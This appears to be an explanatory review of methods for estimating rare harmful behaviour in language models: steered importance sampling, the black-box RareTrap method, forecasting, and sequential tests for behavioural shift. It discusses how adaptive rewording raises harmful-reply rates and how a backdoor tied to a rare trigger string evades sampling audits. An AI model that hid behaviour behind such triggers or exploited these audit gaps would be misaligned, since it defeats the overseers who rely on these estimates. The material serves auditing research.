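Estimating an elicitation probability takes a lot of replies if the behaviour is rare. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by steering the model's activations so that it gives harmful replies more often. They then correct for the steering, a technique called importance sampling. If $c$ is the query, $p_{\text{target}}$ the original model, $q$ the steered version and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ the replies drawn from $q$, the estimate is

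$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i)$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge considers the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful reply that is 1,000 times as likely under the steered model counts as a thousandth of an event. If half of 500 replies were harmful and all had that ratio, the estimate would be 0.05%.

The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. With 500 replies, the researchers could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so it can't be used in most outside audits of commercial models. Its estimates also depend on the judge, and the researchers tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering.

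An estimate for one query is a poor guide to the risk of another. The researchers had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering the original request harmfully, but a 19% chance for the rewording most likely to get a harmful answer.

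Angell and colleagues also used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. This test was fairly easy because they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both parts. New requests on unfamiliar subjects could be harder to predict.

### Tail risk without access to the weights

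*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method that uses only a model's replies. RareTrap draws a random vector and turns it into a prompt using a second model's token embeddings, so the distribution of prompts is exactly defined and can be sampled again. It scores each reply for severity, keeps the prompts with the most severe replies, and generates similar prompts whose replies are at least as severe. It repeats this until it reaches the target severity.

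The probability of reaching that severity is a product of larger, easier probabilities. If each of $m-1$ completed rounds keeps a share $p_0$ of the prompts, and $n_F$ of the $N$ prompts in the last set reach the target, then

$$\hat p = p_0^{\,m-1}\,\frac{n_F}{N}$$

With three completed rounds that each keep a tenth, and 30% of the last set reaching the target, the estimate is 0.03%.

Eshra and colleagues used RareTrap to look for extremely long replies in ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for endless repetition only in the open models. They could estimate a probability with as few as 200 prompts, but those prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a geometric procedure, and people are unlikely to write anything similar. The researchers describe the probabilities as a controlled way of comparing models, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

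All these methods for rare behaviour need someone to name the behaviour first. Jones and colleagues need a test for whether a reply shows it, Angell and colleagues need a judge, and Eshra and colleagues need a severity score. An auditor can use these methods to measure a listed behaviour very precisely, but not to show whether the list is complete.

### Inputs that break the estimates

Every calculation so far assumes that future inputs resemble the sample, and this assumption can fail. In the largest error among their GPT-5.4 forecasts, Williams and colleagues predicted that the model would misuse its browser as a calculator in 1.7 replies per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause seems to have been differences between the simulated and real environments rather than a change in what users asked. Had the environments matched, the largest error would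 have been a factor of about 2.5.

That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation. But these conversations were with an earlier model in the same series. If a new model can do things that its predecessor couldn't, people will ask it to do them, and the old conversations contain few such requests. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would work after such a sudden change.

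A bound of $3/N$ applies to random draws, but someone who wants a harmful reply keeps trying new wordings and can share one that works. A wording that succeeds 19% of the time, like the one for Phi-4, has about a 65% chance of working at least once in five attempts. Such a wording may be extremely rare among ordinary queries and still be easy for a determined user to find. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt their queries to the model's replies.

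Behaviour tied to a rare trigger is the hardest case. Suppose a model behaves badly only when a message contains a particular string of eight random letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a sample of ordinary conversations would almost certainly not contain the trigger. The auditor's low estimate of how often the model behaves badly could be correct, but anyone who knew the string could produce the behaviour at will.

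More sophisticated methods don't solve this. Importance sampling changes how the model replies to a given query, but it doesn't add the missing trigger to the query. The forecasting method extrapolates from queries that already come close to producing the behaviour. If the model behaves normally without the exact trigger, no test query comes close, so the highest scores carry no information about what the trigger does.

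### Claims that can be tested

An auditor can avoid some of these difficulties by claiming less. For instance, a developer can predict how often a named behaviour will occur in a particular kind of traffic, publish the prediction and check it after release. Williams and colleagues predicted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur in GPT-5.4, registered their predictions publicly and checked them after release. They revised the predictions after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

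The forecasts were useful mainly for spotting changes. Across three releases, when the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the researchers predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for an older method based on prompts that had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4 as a whole, their forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Anyone can see this because the forecasts were specific enough to check, unlike a general claim that an audit was thorough.

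Auditors can also test whether a model has changed, a problem that Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, call behavioural shift auditing. They give the same prompts to an earlier model and a newer one, and score every reply from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. The test works like a series of bets that the two sets of scores differ. It starts with a stake of $W_0 = 1$ and, after each batch of $b$ prompts, multiplies the stake by

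$$S_t = e^{-b\epsilon} \prod_{i=1}^{b} \big(1 + \phi(u_i) - \phi(v_i)\big)$$

Here $u_i$ is the earlier model's score on prompt $i$ and $v_i$ is the newer model's. The function $\phi$ is a small neural network that learns from the earlier batches to tell the two models' scores apart. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the largest change the auditor will accept. The stake isn't expected to grow if the change is within $\epsilon$, but it tends to rise if the change is larger, because the network learns to exploit the difference.

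The auditor reports a change once the stake reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. If each batch multiplied the stake by 1.35, reaching 20 would take ten batches. The false-alarm guarantee holds however long the test runs, so the auditor can check after every batch and stop as soon as the result is clear. With an ordinary statistical test, repeated checking would raise the false-alarm rate.

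Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each along the way. With up to 2,000 prompts and no tolerance for change, the test detected a change in even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. The test raised false alarms less than 5% of the time when they compared a model with itself. In another experiment, it almost always detected the difference in translation quality between two models after only 100 prompts.

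The right tolerance depends on the purpose of the audit. In one comparison, the researchers set it to the difference they saw when they changed only how Llama 3 chose its tokens. They had also fine-tuned five versions of the model on unrelated tasks, which made it more toxic. The test flagged all five versions at this tolerance, but not at a much higher one.

This kind of audit requires a score for the behaviour in question, but not a list of everything the model can do. Richter and colleagues note that nobody yet has a reliable score for deception. They also say that the test isn't designed to find backdoors, since a change that affects only a few unusual prompts barely alters the overall scores. If the audit of the earlier model missed a fault, the new model can have the same fault and still get a result of "no change detected".
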